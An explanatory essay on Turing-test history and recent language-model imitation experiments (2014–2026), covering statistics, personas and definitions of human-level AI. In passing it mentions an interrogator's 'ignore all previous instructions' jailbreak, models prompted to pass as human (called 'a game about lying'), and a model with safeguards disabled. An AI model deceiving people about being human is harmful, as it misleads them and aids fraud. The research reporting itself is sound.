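The organisers lifted the restriction on topics in 1995, which answered one of Shieber's complaints. By the last contest, in 2019, they had also replaced the panel of judges with members of the public and dropped the human players, as BBC News' *The hobbyists competing to make AI human* reported. Steve Worswick's chatbot Mitsuku won for the fifth time, according to Swansea University's *Mitsuku wins 2019 Loebner Prize and Best Overall Chatbot at AISB X* (2019). The judges no longer had to choose which player was human,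 but the prize was still for the most human-like chatbot, so chatbots were still being measured against humans.

### Eugene Goostman at the Royal Society

On 6 and 7 June 2014, Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah ran a larger contest at the Royal Society in London. Thirty judges each held one five-minute, three-party test with each of five chatbots.

The most successful chatbot was Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa, Ukraine. Its creator, Vladimir Veselov, explained that a boy of that age can claim to know anything but can't be expected to know everything. Shieber had made the same point about a 1991 entry that posed as a seven-year-old, asking who could refuse such a child the benefit of the doubt.

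The University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) announced that Eugene had convinced 33 per cent of the judges that it was human. It said that a program passes if it is mistaken for a human more than 30 per cent of the time in five-minute conversations, which turned Turing's prediction about the end of the century into a pass mark. The computer scientist Aaronson, in *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News*, objected that Turing had never made 30 per cent the condition for passing. In Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*, Murray Shanahan, a professor of AI there, also disputed that Eugene had passed.

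The pass mark made small differences look important. Eugene had scored 25 per cent in 2008 and 29.17 per cent in 2012, according to the organisers' blog post *Eugene Goostman has done it again!*. In 2014 another chatbot, Elbot, scored 27 per cent, or eight judges out of thirty. Eugene did better by only two judges, yet its result was treated as a historic milestone and Elbot's is hardly remembered.

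#### What the ten judges decided

The claim that Eugene convinced ten judges is wrong. *Can machines think?* (Warwick and Shah, 2015) includes the ten conversations, with notes on each verdict. The judges could mark a player as human, machine or unsure. Six of the ten marked Eugene as human, and four were unsure. Warwick and Shah counted the unsure judges as successes for Eugene because they had not made the "right identification", Turing's phrase. But an unsure judge has not been convinced, so Eugene convinced only six of the thirty judges, or 20 per cent.

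The contest had also dropped the forced choice. The judges knew that each pair contained one person and one machine, yet four of them marked both players as human. Only two judges marked Eugene as human and the person as a machine. A third marked the person as a machine and was unsure about Eugene. These three would presumably have picked Eugene if forced to choose. Seven others, including the four who marked both as human, gave both players the same mark, so their choice can't be predicted. The remaining twenty leaned towards the person. Eugene's win rate under Turing's rules would therefore have been between 10 and 33 per cent.

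The human players also made things easier for Eugene. In Turing's game the person tries to help the interrogator, but Warwick and Shah asked these players only to be themselves, without revealing who they were. When a judge asked one of them "are you a computer?", he replied "What do you think?"

#### The margin of error

Suppose we accept the figure of ten judges. A different thirty would have given a somewhat different result, and the usual measure of that variation is the standard error:

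$$\sqrt{\frac{0.33 \times 0.67}{30}} \approx 0.086.$$

The 95 per cent margin of error is about twice this, or 17 percentage points. Eugene's score of 33 per cent is therefore consistent with fooling anywhere from a sixth to half of such judges. Reducing the margin to the three points between Eugene's score and the pass mark would take nearly 800 judges.

A weaker program could easily have reached ten by luck. If a chatbot really fools a quarter of judges, it has about a 20 per cent chance of fooling ten or more out of thirty. With five such chatbots in a contest, and assuming that their results are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is

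$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67.$$

So a contest between five programs that all fall short of the mark would still produce a "pass" about two times in three.

Turing's prediction was about the chance that an average interrogator would be right, and a single small sample can't establish that chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes this criticism of both Eugene's result and PC Therapist's. PC Therapist fooled five of ten judges, a result with a margin of error of 31 percentage points. If 30 per cent were enough, it would have passed in 1991. Warwick answers that a true test doesn't restrict the topic. That rules out the 1991 contest, but Eugene's thirty judges are still a small sample.

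### Hayes and Ford on the test and on flight

Hayes and Ford attacked the Turing test in 1995, four years after the first Loebner contest. They were careless with Turing's numbers, attributing to him ten-minute conversations and a machine that succeeds 70 per cent of the time, but their main objections don't depend on those numbers.

Hayes and Ford argue that the test is a kind of experiment psychology students learn to avoid, one that succeeds by finding nothing. If a judge finds no difference between the players, there may be none, or the judge may have asked the wrong questions. With only a few rounds, luck can hide a real difference. With enough rounds, an experimenter can show that a certain kind of judge does hardly better than chance, but not that a cleverer judge would also fail. Hayes and Ford mention research suggesting that American women use more colour words than men, such as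 "crimson" for what a man would call red. A judge in the man-and-woman game could look out for this until the men learned to do it too, and then researchers might find another difference, so the game has no stable end point.

The rules also reward the wrong kind of thinking. A player has to work out how to seem human and be ready to make the other player seem mechanical, so Hayes and Ford conclude that the test calls for "an artificial con artist". One Loebner winner mistyped words on purpose and then corrected them at the speed of a human typist.

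Hayes and Ford think this goal has led people in the field to disown its successes. In 1995 companies were using expert systems, programs that applied specialist knowledge to one kind of problem. Critics called them "brittle" because they failed at anything else, though nobody says that of a dishwasher because it can't wash clothes. Hayes and Ford blame the Turing test for this double standard. They quote a magazine writer who in 1994 called traditional AI "a backwater" because no program could converse convincingly. The quotation shows that one critic judged the field by conversation, but hardly that Turing was the reason.

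Hayes and Ford use flight to examine how inventors make progress, where French had used it to examine what a test can recognise. For centuries people tried to fly by copying birds, and a textbook of 1911 still included flapping wings. Copying made sense while nobody knew which features mattered. But the Wright brothers succeeded by solving lift, stability, control and the ratio of power to weight as separate problems, using things no bird has, such as a launching catapult. Engineers learned how the aerofoil (the cross-section that gives a wing its lift) works from experiments with machines, and only then could they recognise one in a gull's wing. Aeroplanes can now fly at three times the speed of sound but can't land on a branch, and Hayes and Ford expect AI to be just as uneven, surpassing people in some ways and lagging behind them in others.

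The comparison with birds and aeroplanes is a good argument against adding deliberate typing errors to make a chatbot seem human. It works less well as a forecast. Modern language models gained wide-ranging ability by learning to imitate enormous amounts of human writing, even though their engineers did not copy the brain. Hayes and Ford also wrote that a truly human-like program would be nearly useless. People do find chatbots useful for their human-like command of language, but also because they answer in seconds and can draw on more facts than any person knows.

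### Whose test were they attacking?

Gonçalves replies that Hayes and Ford were criticising Weizenbaum's version of the test, which was about fooling people. In 1962 Weizenbaum published "How to Make a Computer Appear Intelligent", with the stress on "appear", and ELIZA followed within four years. Turing had expected his own project to take fifty years because he wanted a machine that learned. The Loebner Prize, whose first three winners were all versions of PC Therapist, then spread Weizenbaum's version of the test. By 1995 such contests had shaped what people thought the Turing test was, and Hayes and Ford interpreted the 1950 paper accordingly.

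Gonçalves is right about the contests, because PC Therapist learned nothing and used ELIZA's tricks. His claim that Turing ruled out machines built to deceive is too strong, because the machine in Turing's own paper makes deliberate arithmetic mistakes.

Gonçalves also judges Weizenbaum harshly, who mentioned Turing's test in passing and immediately asked what experimental design would make it more rigorous. Weizenbaum saw "a certain danger" in how easily ELIZA created an illusion of understanding, and said he was explaining the program in order to destroy its magic. In 1991 he was still disturbed by how easily people were fooled. Loebner did more than Weizenbaum to turn the game into a contest.

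The reply also leaves some of Hayes and Ford's objections unanswered, because they apply to Turing's own game. A machine that learned to converse over fifty years would still have to hide any inhuman talents to win, and a cleverer judge might still catch it.

### Machines, judges and a control

A contest can compare programs that face the same judges. At the Royal Society, ten judges failed to identify Eugene as a machine, and two failed to identify Cleverbot, the weakest entry. Chance would rarely produce a gap that wide, though it could easily produce the gap between Eugene and Elbot. But the comparison shows only which program was better at passing for human. Warwick and Shah attribute much of Eugene's success to the way it changed the subject and asked the judges about their jobs and home towns.

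The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who chaired the Loebner committee, expected the prize to teach people little about AI for a long time, but perhaps something about social psychology. The verdicts on human players support him. In 1991 three judges took Cynthia Clay for a machine, at least one because she knew too much about Shakespeare. In 2014 a woman was asked how many left hands she had and answered, "The same as right hands." The judge marked her as a machine and gave her 20 out of 100 for human-like conversation. Another judge correctly identified Eugene as a machine but gave it 100 for human-like conversation.

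Shieber doubted that the prize could support firm conclusions in psychology, because it wasn't designed as a controlled experiment. One simple control is to test ELIZA alongside newer programs, as recent experimenters have done. If judges often mistake ELIZA for a person, a newer program's score may reflect their credulity more than its ability.

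## Language models in controlled Turing tests, 2024 to 2026

Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4 in a two-party Turing test in 2024, with ELIZA as a control. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time. This did not show how GPT-4 would do in a direct comparison with a person, because each interrogator had one hidden partner and could compare it only with a general idea of how people talk. In earlier three-party tests, which included a real person for comparison, interrogators had identified older language models more than 90 per cent of the time.

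*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) repeated that harder version with newer models. Jones and Bergen posted two studies as a preprint in March 2025, and the journal *PNAS* published them with a third in May 2026.

### How the experiments worked

The first study used 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego. The second used 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the hidden human.

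The interrogator saw two chats on a split screen and sent the first message in each. Players could send only one message at a time, of up to 300 characters, and the software delayed the machine's replies according to their length. After five minutes at most, the interrogator had to pick the human, rate their confidence and give a reason. Nobody found out between rounds whether they had been right. The two studies produced 1,023 usable rounds, typically lasting about four minutes.

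Jones and Bergen preregistered the studies, which means that they put their hypotheses on record before collecting the data.

The machine was GPT-4.5 or GPT-4o from OpenAI, LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta, or ELIZA. All three language models received a basic prompt, which told them that they were in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that they were human. It also gave them facts that a human player would know, such as recent news and what the participants were being paid. In other rounds, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also received a persona prompt, which told them to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen had chosen this persona after trying five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study.

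### Win rates with and without a persona

A machine's win rate is the share of rounds in which the interrogator picks it as the human. The table gives the win rates in per cent and shows which machines would pass if the pass mark were 30 or 50 per cent.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | All rounds | Mark of 30 | Mark of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69 | 76 | 73 | pass | pass |
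| LLaMa-3.1, persona | 45 | 65 | 56 | pass | pass |
| LLaMa-3.1, no persona | 26 | 47 | 38 | pass | fail |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28 | 42 | 36 | pass | fail |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 | fail | fail |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17 | 25 | 21 | fail | fail |

Giving GPT-4.5 a persona doubled its win rate. GPT-4o, tested without a persona, did no better than a program from the 1960s, but in an earlier two-party test, interrogators had judged GPT-4o with a persona to be human 77 per cent of the time.

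Jones and Bergen argue that a model can pass even if it needs such detailed instructions, because every program needs instructions of some kind, ELIZA included, and engineers could train the same behaviour into a model so that it needed no prompt. That seems right about whether these systems can pass. But people had worked out which character would be convincing, and the models did not work it out for themselves when Jones and Bergen told them only to seem human. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models could appear human-like but were perhaps less able to figure out what that would take.

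The third study gave interrogators fifteen minutes instead of five to identify the machine, and didn't let them stop early. It used 205 new people from Prolific, who played 396 rounds with a median of 22 messages per chat. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. With the persona, GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its rounds and LLaMa 56 per cent, while ELIZA won 17 per cent. GPT-5's win rate was only just statistically significantly above 50 per cent. ELIZA and LLaMa both did about ten points worse than they had with Prolific interrogators in the five-minute study, but with samples of this size either drop could be due to chance.

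### The same score under different pass marks

GPT-4.5 without a persona won 36 per cent of its 141 rounds. That passes the Turing test by the 30 per cent mark that the University of Reading applied to Eugene Goostman, but fails by a 50 per cent mark. Among the undergraduates alone, its win rate was 28 per cent, which is below both marks.

Under Jones and Bergen's rule, as in their 2024 test, a machine can score below 50 per cent and still pass if chance could easily explain the shortfall. LLaMa with a persona therefore passed among the undergraduates with 45 per cent.

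The difficulty is that luck can explain more when there are fewer rounds. GPT-4.5 without a persona won 42 per cent of 76 rounds against Prolific interrogators. The usual test statistic is the shortfall divided by the standard error:

$$z = \frac{0.42 - 0.50}{\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 76}} \approx -1.4.$$

A score counts as significantly below chance when $z$ is under about −1.64, so by this rule GPT-4.5 passed with that group even without a persona. With the same win rate over four times as many rounds, $z$ would have been about −2.8 and GPT-4.5 would have failed. A researcher could therefore make a machine more likely to pass by running a smaller experiment.

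Jones and Bergen know that they are trying to confirm the absence of a difference, a weakness Hayes and Ford complained of in 1995. They use ELIZA as a safeguard. Interrogators in both groups identified ELIZA far more often than chance would predict, so the experiments were large enough, and the interrogators attentive enough, to expose a poor imitator, though they might still have missed a slightly imperfect one. Jones and Bergen don't claim that the models robustly pass without a persona, since both models fell clearly short with the undergraduates.

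A small sample cannot explain the success of GPT-4.5 with the persona, because its 73 per cent is significantly *above* chance in both groups.

### What a win rate above 50 per cent means

Strictly speaking, GPT-4.5 was distinguishable from a person. Interrogators picked it as the human in 73 per cent of rounds, too often to have been guessing. They were noticing some difference between the players and drawing the wrong conclusion from it. Someone who reversed every verdict would have identified GPT-4.5 correctly in those rounds.

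Jones and Bergen conclude that this doesn't amount to failing. People differ in how human they seem in a chat. If two people played each other over many rounds, one might easily win 73 per cent of them by being funnier or more relaxed, and nobody would think the winner wasn't human. On this view, GPT-4.5 resembled an unusually convincing person.

One proposed explanation for how a machine could outdo real people is that interrogators compare each player with their own ideas of a human and an AI, rather than measuring humanness directly. A machine can win by seeming more like their idea of a human, and less like their idea of an AI, than the person in the other chat, who may happen to write in complete sentences or know too much.

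The comparison was also somewhat lopsided. Jones and Bergen had picked the persona because it did best in a trial, whereas the human players played as themselves. The researchers suggest that people might have equalled GPT-4.5 if they, too, had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. Until somebody tries this, the 73 per cent result shows that a well-chosen character beats the average volunteer, but not that the model is more humanlike than people are.

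People's ideas about how machines write can change quickly, and win rates may change with them. If judges came to associate lowercase slang with chatbots, a persona that writes this way could start to lose.

### What the interrogators asked

Turing's sample questions were about a sonnet, a sum and a chess problem. Jones and Bergen's interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games, asking about the other player's day or job. In half the games they asked about opinions, feelings, experiences or humour. They asked directly whether a player was human in 19 per cent of games, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent.

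Asking about the weather or about human experiences was popular but was among the least effective strategies, probably because models learn from a great deal of writing about such experiences. French had expected questions about bodily experience to defeat any machine that hadn't lived a human life. Interrogators did best when they typed something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", such as telling the player to ignore all previous instructions. Few did either, and those who did may have been better interrogators in general.

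The undergraduates asked more questions about logic and mathematics than the Prolific workers, who asked more about emotions. But the undergraduates were more accurate with nearly every kind of question, so their choice of questions can't fully explain their higher accuracy. Playing against fellow students may have helped them, since they could ask about campus lunch spots or the latest slang. Even so, they usually picked GPT-4.5 with its persona as the human over the fellow student. Age, education, knowledge of language models and regular use of chatbots made no consistent difference to accuracy.

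Interrogators mostly cited the players' manner when explaining their verdicts. They mentioned writing style in 27 per cent of cases and the flow of the conversation in 23 per cent, and many said only that they could tell. Some of the most accurate verdicts were based on what a player didn't know. One interrogator judged a player to be human because the player "didn't know something that any AI should know". Others chose ELIZA because it seemed sarcastic, or too rude to be an AI. ELIZA had fooled people sixty years earlier by seeming understanding, but in these tests it sometimes passed as human because it seemed too unhelpful to be a modern chatbot.

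### From intelligence to humanlikeness

Bergen told UC San Diego that the Turing test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness." In 1950, a machine would have failed mainly because it couldn't answer the questions. Models now answer many questions better and faster than people, so showing how much they know can give them away. The models that passed did so partly by making the kinds of mistakes people make.

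Jones and Bergen still think the test provides one kind of evidence about intelligence, among several. They argue that a model might fail for superficial reasons but couldn't pass by superficial tricks alone, since in a three-party test it has to seem more human than a real person about half the time. This argument is weaker than they suggest. If interrogators treat slang and typing errors as signs of a human, a machine that uses them can beat a careful writer who doesn't. Competing against a real person makes a trick less likely to work only if the interrogator is looking for something the trick can't supply.

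Slang doesn't account for all of GPT-5's success. ELIZA won 17 per cent of the fifteen-minute rounds with its tricks. To win 59 per cent, GPT-5 had to follow about two dozen messages on whatever the interrogator brought up and stay in character throughout. No program in Weizenbaum's day had the command of language this takes. The win rate doesn't separate the effect of this ability from that of the choice of character.

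Jones and Bergen also make central an idea that Turing's rules only hinted at, describing the test as at its core "a measure of substitutability", meaning whether a machine can stand in for a person without anyone noticing. They infer that models could take over parts of jobs that consist of brief conversations, and could replace some conversations with strangers, friends or partners. But going unnoticed for fifteen minutes is neither necessary nor sufficient for doing a job. A customer who wants a refund may be happy to deal with a chatbot that says it is one, but not with a chatbot that passes as human and gets the amount wrong. The result bears more directly on fraud, where the fraudster needs the machine to go unnoticed, and Jones described the test to UC San Diego as "a game about lying for the models".

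### A stricter test that GPT-4-Turbo failed

Two months before Jones and Bergen posted their preprint, Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025), based mainly at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, reported the opposite result in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*. They argued that nobody had yet followed Turing's instructions rigorously, and objected to the five-minute limit and the 30 per cent mark, which others had taken from his prediction. They also noted that the young, slangy persona in Jones and Bergen's 2024 test had much in common with Eugene Goostman, and suspected that this persona explained the pass.

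In Temtsin and colleagues' game, each interrogator sat alone in a room with two laptops, one for each hidden player, and had no time limit. To give a verdict, they stuck a note saying "COMPUTER" on one laptop and "HUMAN" on the other, then left the room. Everyone first practised on a dummy chatbot that asked about things like their favourite rugby team. The researchers excluded computer science and philosophy students from this game because Turing had wanted judges who weren't experts.

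They also ran Turing's man-and-woman game to measure how often the man succeeds, a figure missing from Turing's paper. Interrogators correctly identified the man in 16 of 37 usable trials, so he succeeded 57 per cent of the time. They identified GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, in 36 of 37 usable trials, giving it a win rate of 3 per cent, which is below every proposed pass mark.

The figure of 57 per cent is a rough estimate of Turing's own standard. With 37 trials the margin of error is about 16 points, so the men's true success rate could be anywhere from 41 to 73 per cent. Temtsin and colleagues conclude that 50 per cent is a reasonable substitute that requires far fewer resources. If 57 per cent were the pass mark in Jones and Bergen's five-minute rounds, GPT-4.5 with a persona would pass and LLaMa would miss by less than a percentage point, which would be a poor reason to put the two models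 in different categories.

Temtsin and colleagues attribute the difference between their result and Jones and Bergen's earlier ones to the time limit. Their games with the computer lasted about 14 minutes on average, and only 4 of the 74 trials ended within five minutes. They recommend allowing 44 minutes, or at least 24 to 34. But later evidence goes against this explanation. Games in Jones and Bergen's third study lasted 15 minutes, slightly longer than Temtsin and colleagues' average, and both language models passed. Temtsin and colleagues also found no link between the length of a game and whether the interrogator was right, although interrogators made only one mistake about the computer, which left very little variation in accuracy to explain.

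The model and its prompt are more likely causes. GPT-4-Turbo was older than GPT-4.5, and the New Zealand team chose it partly because it cost less than GPT-4. They told it to play a student at their university but to use formal language, in answers of up to two sentences with frequent grammatical errors, which is not how most students chat. The prompt also told the model to wait before answering, as if thinking and typing, which a language model can't do without additional software. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, GPT-4o without a persona lost nearly four out of five rounds within five minutes, so a model of that generation with an unsuitable prompt would probably do badly.

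That still leaves a gap between 21 per cent and 3 per cent. The New Zealand interrogators may have been more careful than people playing several rounds online because they were in a laboratory, had a rehearsal and had only one game to concentrate on. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time. An obvious next step would be to test a newer model, with the slangy persona, under the New Zealand laboratory conditions.

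Temtsin and colleagues ended by declining to guess when a machine would have any chance of passing. They quoted Turing, who said in 1952 that it would take at least a hundred years.

### People and AIs judging one another

*Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) uses both people and language models as judges, whereas the earlier tests used only people. The hotel is an online chat service in which a program called the RoomManager randomly puts guests into rooms of four, under the names A, B, C and D. Guests may be people or language models, and nobody knows how many of each are in the room. They chat for three minutes about anything they like. The RoomManager then asks every guest to name the humans and sends them all back to the lobby to wait for another room.

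The design removes two constraints. Guests needn't take turns, so they can send three messages in a row or ignore a question, as people do in group chats. An interrogator also can't work out one guest's identity from another's, because a room might contain four people or only one. Interrogators must still label each guest as either human or not.

Seventeen people and 19 AI guests took part. The people's accuracy was 72 per cent and the AIs' was 47 per cent. Di Maio and colleagues describe how they calculated accuracy in two different ways. In one place they say that an answer counted as correct only if it named all the humans among the other three guests and nobody else. There are $2^3 = 8$ possible answers, so random guessing would succeed 12.5 per cent of the time, and the AIs did far better than that. But the paper's charts present accuracy as the share of individual guests labelled correctly.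 Random guessing would then score 50 per cent, slightly more than the AIs did. The people did better than the AIs on either reading. The AIs tended to take other AIs for humans.

The AIs were recognizable because they wrote too much. People wrote about five words per message, while the AIs wrote more than three times as many and sent about three and a half times as many messages. People also made about twice as many spelling mistakes as the AIs. Of the four underlying models, the one with the worst spelling was the hardest for people to identify, and the one with the best spelling was the easiest. With so few people, this is only a hint, but it fits the reasons Jones and Bergen's interrogators gave.

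The result is weak evidence about the best systems of 2026. All four models were small enough to run on modest hardware, and 13 of the 17 people came from computing. Di Maio and colleagues compare their experiment with the 2023 online game *Human or Not?*, which attracted over 1.5 million players in its first month. After two-minute chats with one partner, players correctly judged whether the partner was a person or a bot 68 per cent of the time overall, and 60 per cent when it was a bot. The hotel's design is more interesting than its scores, because it treats telling people from machines as a skill that machines can have too.

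### Six tasks in language and vision

A program that imitates people well in conversation might imitate them badly at other tasks. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues tested imitation on six tasks in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2026). They collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems, then ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges. The 2025 preprint, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, gives the results for each task.

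In most of these tests, the judge didn't question anybody. A judge saw one finished answer, such as a caption for a photograph, and said whether a person or a machine had produced it. Half the answers came from people. To allow for judges who lean towards one answer, Zhang and colleagues combine the two kinds of correct verdict into a score that they call imitation detectability:

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[P(\text{judged human} \mid \text{human}) + P(\text{judged machine} \mid \text{machine})\right].$$

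The score $D$ is 1 if judges identify every machine and never mistake a person for one, and 0.5 if the machine imitates people perfectly. In the conversation task, judges recognised 66 per cent of the human speakers and 47 per cent of the machines, which gives $D = (0.66 + 0.47)/2 \approx 0.57$. The table shows the results for human judges, averaged over the AI systems that did each task.

| Task | What the judge saw | Humans judged human | Machines judged machine | $D$ |
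|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image captioning | A picture and a caption | 67% | 46% | 0.57 |
| Word association | A word and a one-word response | 58% | 47% | 0.53 |
| Conversation | The transcript of a chat | 66% | 47% | 0.57 |
| Colour estimation | A picture and its main colour | 55% | 61% | 0.58 |
| Object detection | A picture and three things in it | 53% | 63% | 0.58 |
| Attention prediction | Eye movements over a picture | 63% | 50% | 0.57 |

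All six scores are close to 0.5, but not always for the same reason. A one-word answer gives a judge very little information. In the attention task, Zhang and colleagues sometimes showed eye movements recorded on a different picture, and judges did no better than chance at identifying them. The judges found eye movements hard to interpret, so their mistakes on this task are poor evidence that the machines imitated people well.

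GPT-4o attempted all six tasks and scored between 0.44 and 0.56. Its lowest score was for naming objects. A score below 0.5 means that judges were wrong more often than right, much as they were about GPT-4.5 in Jones and Bergen's rounds. Many of the other systems were several years old when the journal article appeared.

#### When judges could ask questions

Zhang and colleagues also ran a live three-party test of conversation, in which a judge questioned a person and GPT-3.5-Turbo through a phone app. The judges correctly identified the machine every time, even when the human players tried to pass for machines. GPT-3.5-Turbo sometimes refused a question with a reply that identified it as an AI program. When the researchers switched to a LLaMa model with its safeguards disabled, judges made mistakes, though fewer as the conversations went on.

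The low scores in the table come from a much easier test than Turing's, because someone reading a transcript can't ask follow-up questions. The live results also suggest that some early failures by chatbots were due to their makers' rules about honesty and safety, not to a lack of conversational skill.

#### Machines as judges

Most of the AI judges were simple statistical classifiers, which learn from labelled examples to sort answers into two groups. Given the captions without the pictures, one classifier correctly identified 72 per cent of the human captions and 83 per cent of the machine ones. In the object task, another identified 90 per cent of the human answers and 72 per cent of the machine ones. The classifiers beat people clearly in four tasks and narrowly in conversation, where the classifiers saw only single sentences. People did better than the classifiers in the colour task.

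The comparison wasn't quite fair, since the classifiers had trained on thousands of examples and most of the people on none. When Zhang and colleagues gave both sides the same small number of examples with feedback, people overtook the classifier on captions and matched it on conversation. AI experts were also better than other people at recognising machine answers.

The most telling case is Blenderbot, an older chatbot from Meta. Human judges labelled its conversations with other AIs as human 67 per cent of the time, slightly more often than they did conversations between two people. Yet Blenderbot was the easiest chatbot for the classifier to identify. The classifier was a very simple program, but it was the cleverer judge that Hayes and Ford had warned about. A claim that a machine is indistinguishable from a person is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the judge.

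### Imitating people and doing a task well

Zhang and colleagues found hardly any correlation between how well systems passed for human and how well they did on ordinary measures of performance. For instance, the captioning system GIT had a higher performance score than BLIP, but BLIP's captions were better at passing for human.

They use an example to explain why a machine can be accurate without imitating people well. If a photograph shows a mostly hidden dog that people tend to mistake for a wolf, a machine that answers "wolf" is wrong but imitates people better than one that correctly answers "dog". Captions can also be accurate but unlike a person's, as when GPT-4 described a striking picture correctly but missed what made it striking to people.

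The finding is narrower than the paper's abstract suggests, because it comes from one task out of six, image captioning, and from a handful of systems. The performance scores, BLEU and CIDEr, also depend on people, since they measure how closely a machine's caption matches captions people wrote. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared two human-based measures, similarity to people's wording and seeming human to a judge, and even these ranked the systems differently.

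Jones and Bergen's persona prompt is better evidence for the same point, because it came from an experiment. The persona raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36 to 73 per cent without changing what the model knew or could do. GPT-4o and ELIZA also had similar win rates. Win rate therefore can't be used on its own to rank machines by ability.

Some measurements now support Hayes and Ford, who argued in 1995, using the example of aeroplanes, that machines don't necessarily look more human as they get better at a task. This matters for the use of humans as a yardstick, because people often assume that the two go together and that one scale can measure both. Zhang and colleagues would keep imitation tests as a separate measure, useful to anyone who needs to know whether an online account belongs to a person. A charity choosing software to describe photographs to blind people would want the machine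 that says "dog", and should look at the other measures.

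## Human level as the goal of AI research, and the 2026 dispute over whether it has been reached

Ordinary performance tests ignore whether a machine's answers sound human, but most still compare its score with a person's. AI researchers were describing their goal in terms of people before the field's first meeting. In 2026 four professors announced in *Nature* that machines had reached human-level intelligence. The computer scientist Peter Denning published a book arguing that they may never reach it, and seven researchers wrote in *Science* that progress in AI isn't a climb towards human level.

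### The Dartmouth definition

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) planned a two-month, ten-man study at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. They started from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form concepts, improve themselves and solve "kinds of problems now reserved for humans".

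In a passage that Gonçalves quotes, the Dartmouth proposal defines the AI problem as getting a machine to act in ways that people would call intelligent "if a human were so behaving". This definition also uses humans as the standard, but it is less demanding than Turing's game. A machine that adds too fast reveals itself as a machine in the game, but under the Dartmouth definition its speed counts in its favour, since people would call a person who added that fast intelligent. Researchers can also apply the definition to one task at a time, so a program that proves theorems but can't hold a conversation has solved part of the problem.

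Gonçalves traces the Dartmouth definition to Turing. Claude Shannon, one of the proposal's four authors, visited Turing in Manchester in October 1950 and cited the *Mind* paper in 1953. That year he and McCarthy invited Turing to contribute to a book. In its preface they praised "the Turing definition of thinking" for avoiding notions such as consciousness, but noticed that a machine might satisfy it by looking up replies in a suitable dictionary. Block published his version of that objection 25 years later. In 2013, Minsky summed up the Turing test in words close to the Dartmouth definition. The early contacts make the connection likely, though Minsky's remark is weak evidence of what the four had in mind in 1955.

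In the late 1960s Minsky described AI as the science of getting machines to do what "would require intelligence if done by men". A pocket calculator meets this definition, because a person needs intelligence to do long multiplication. So we can use the definition to decide whether a task belongs to AI research, but not whether a machine that does the task is intelligent. Minsky didn't think the Turing test could settle that either. In 2013 he called it "a joke, sort of", and said Turing had never intended it as the way to decide whether a machine is intelligent.

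### From single tasks to nearly all of them

Later definitions required much more than success at one task. *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test* (Hernández-Orallo, 2020) quotes two of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a human-level machine as one that can do human professions at least as well as a typical person. Murray Shanahan defines it as one that can match people in every, or nearly every, sphere of intellectual activity. Many people use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the same goal. The term dates from 1997, according to *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* in Scientific American. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

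A machine can meet one of these definitions and not another. Suppose a program did every kind of office work better than a typical employee but couldn't repair a boiler. It might meet Shanahan's definition, and perhaps OpenAI's, but it would fail Bostrom's, since plumbing is a profession.

The choice of definition can also have legal consequences. In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that a panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Some of Microsoft's rights depended on the answer, and a contract like this requires a yes or a no even if AGI is a matter of degree.

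### The human line on benchmark charts

A benchmark is a set of tasks on which researchers compare programs. Charts of the results often show human performance as a horizontal line, with AI scores rising towards it over the years. Hernández-Orallo's example is CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs that a program has to sort into ten categories. People supplied the correct answers, so a program scores 100 per cent by always agreeing with them. The human line is lower because the average person sometimes disagrees with the official label. A program above the line therefore matches other people's labels more often than the average person does, which is a questionable basis for calling its vision superhuman.

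Once programs reach human level on a task, researchers usually move on to a harder one. Hernández-Orallo borrows the name "challenge-solve-and-replace" for this cycle. For example, researchers replaced the language benchmark GLUE with SuperGLUE, and the computer game StarCraft with StarCraft II.

A benchmark is worth replacing when every program scores near the maximum, because the results no longer show which is best. It is also worth replacing if programs have found a shortcut, like Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's movements. Neither reason depends on whether programs have reached human level. If they can still improve well beyond that level without using shortcuts, the benchmark is still useful.

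#### The AI effect

The AI effect, as Gonçalves describes it, is the tendency to assume that a task requires intelligence until a machine succeeds at it, and then to decide that it doesn't. Chess is the usual example. It had long been a symbol of thinking, but it mattered much less in discussions of intelligence after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. According to Scientific American, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people stop treating such tasks as signs of intelligence to preserve humanity's distinction.

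That explains some of the revisions, but others are reasonable. McCarthy was disappointed with Deep Blue because its makers had relied on brute computing power, where earlier programmers had tried to capture the expertise of human players. He pointed out that Deep Blue needed many millions of times as much computing as a person does. His reaction was reasonable because he had learned something about how Deep Blue got its result, like someone who finds out that Block's Jones was copying grandmasters' moves. A critic who downgrades a task without knowing anything about the machine's method doesn't have that justification.

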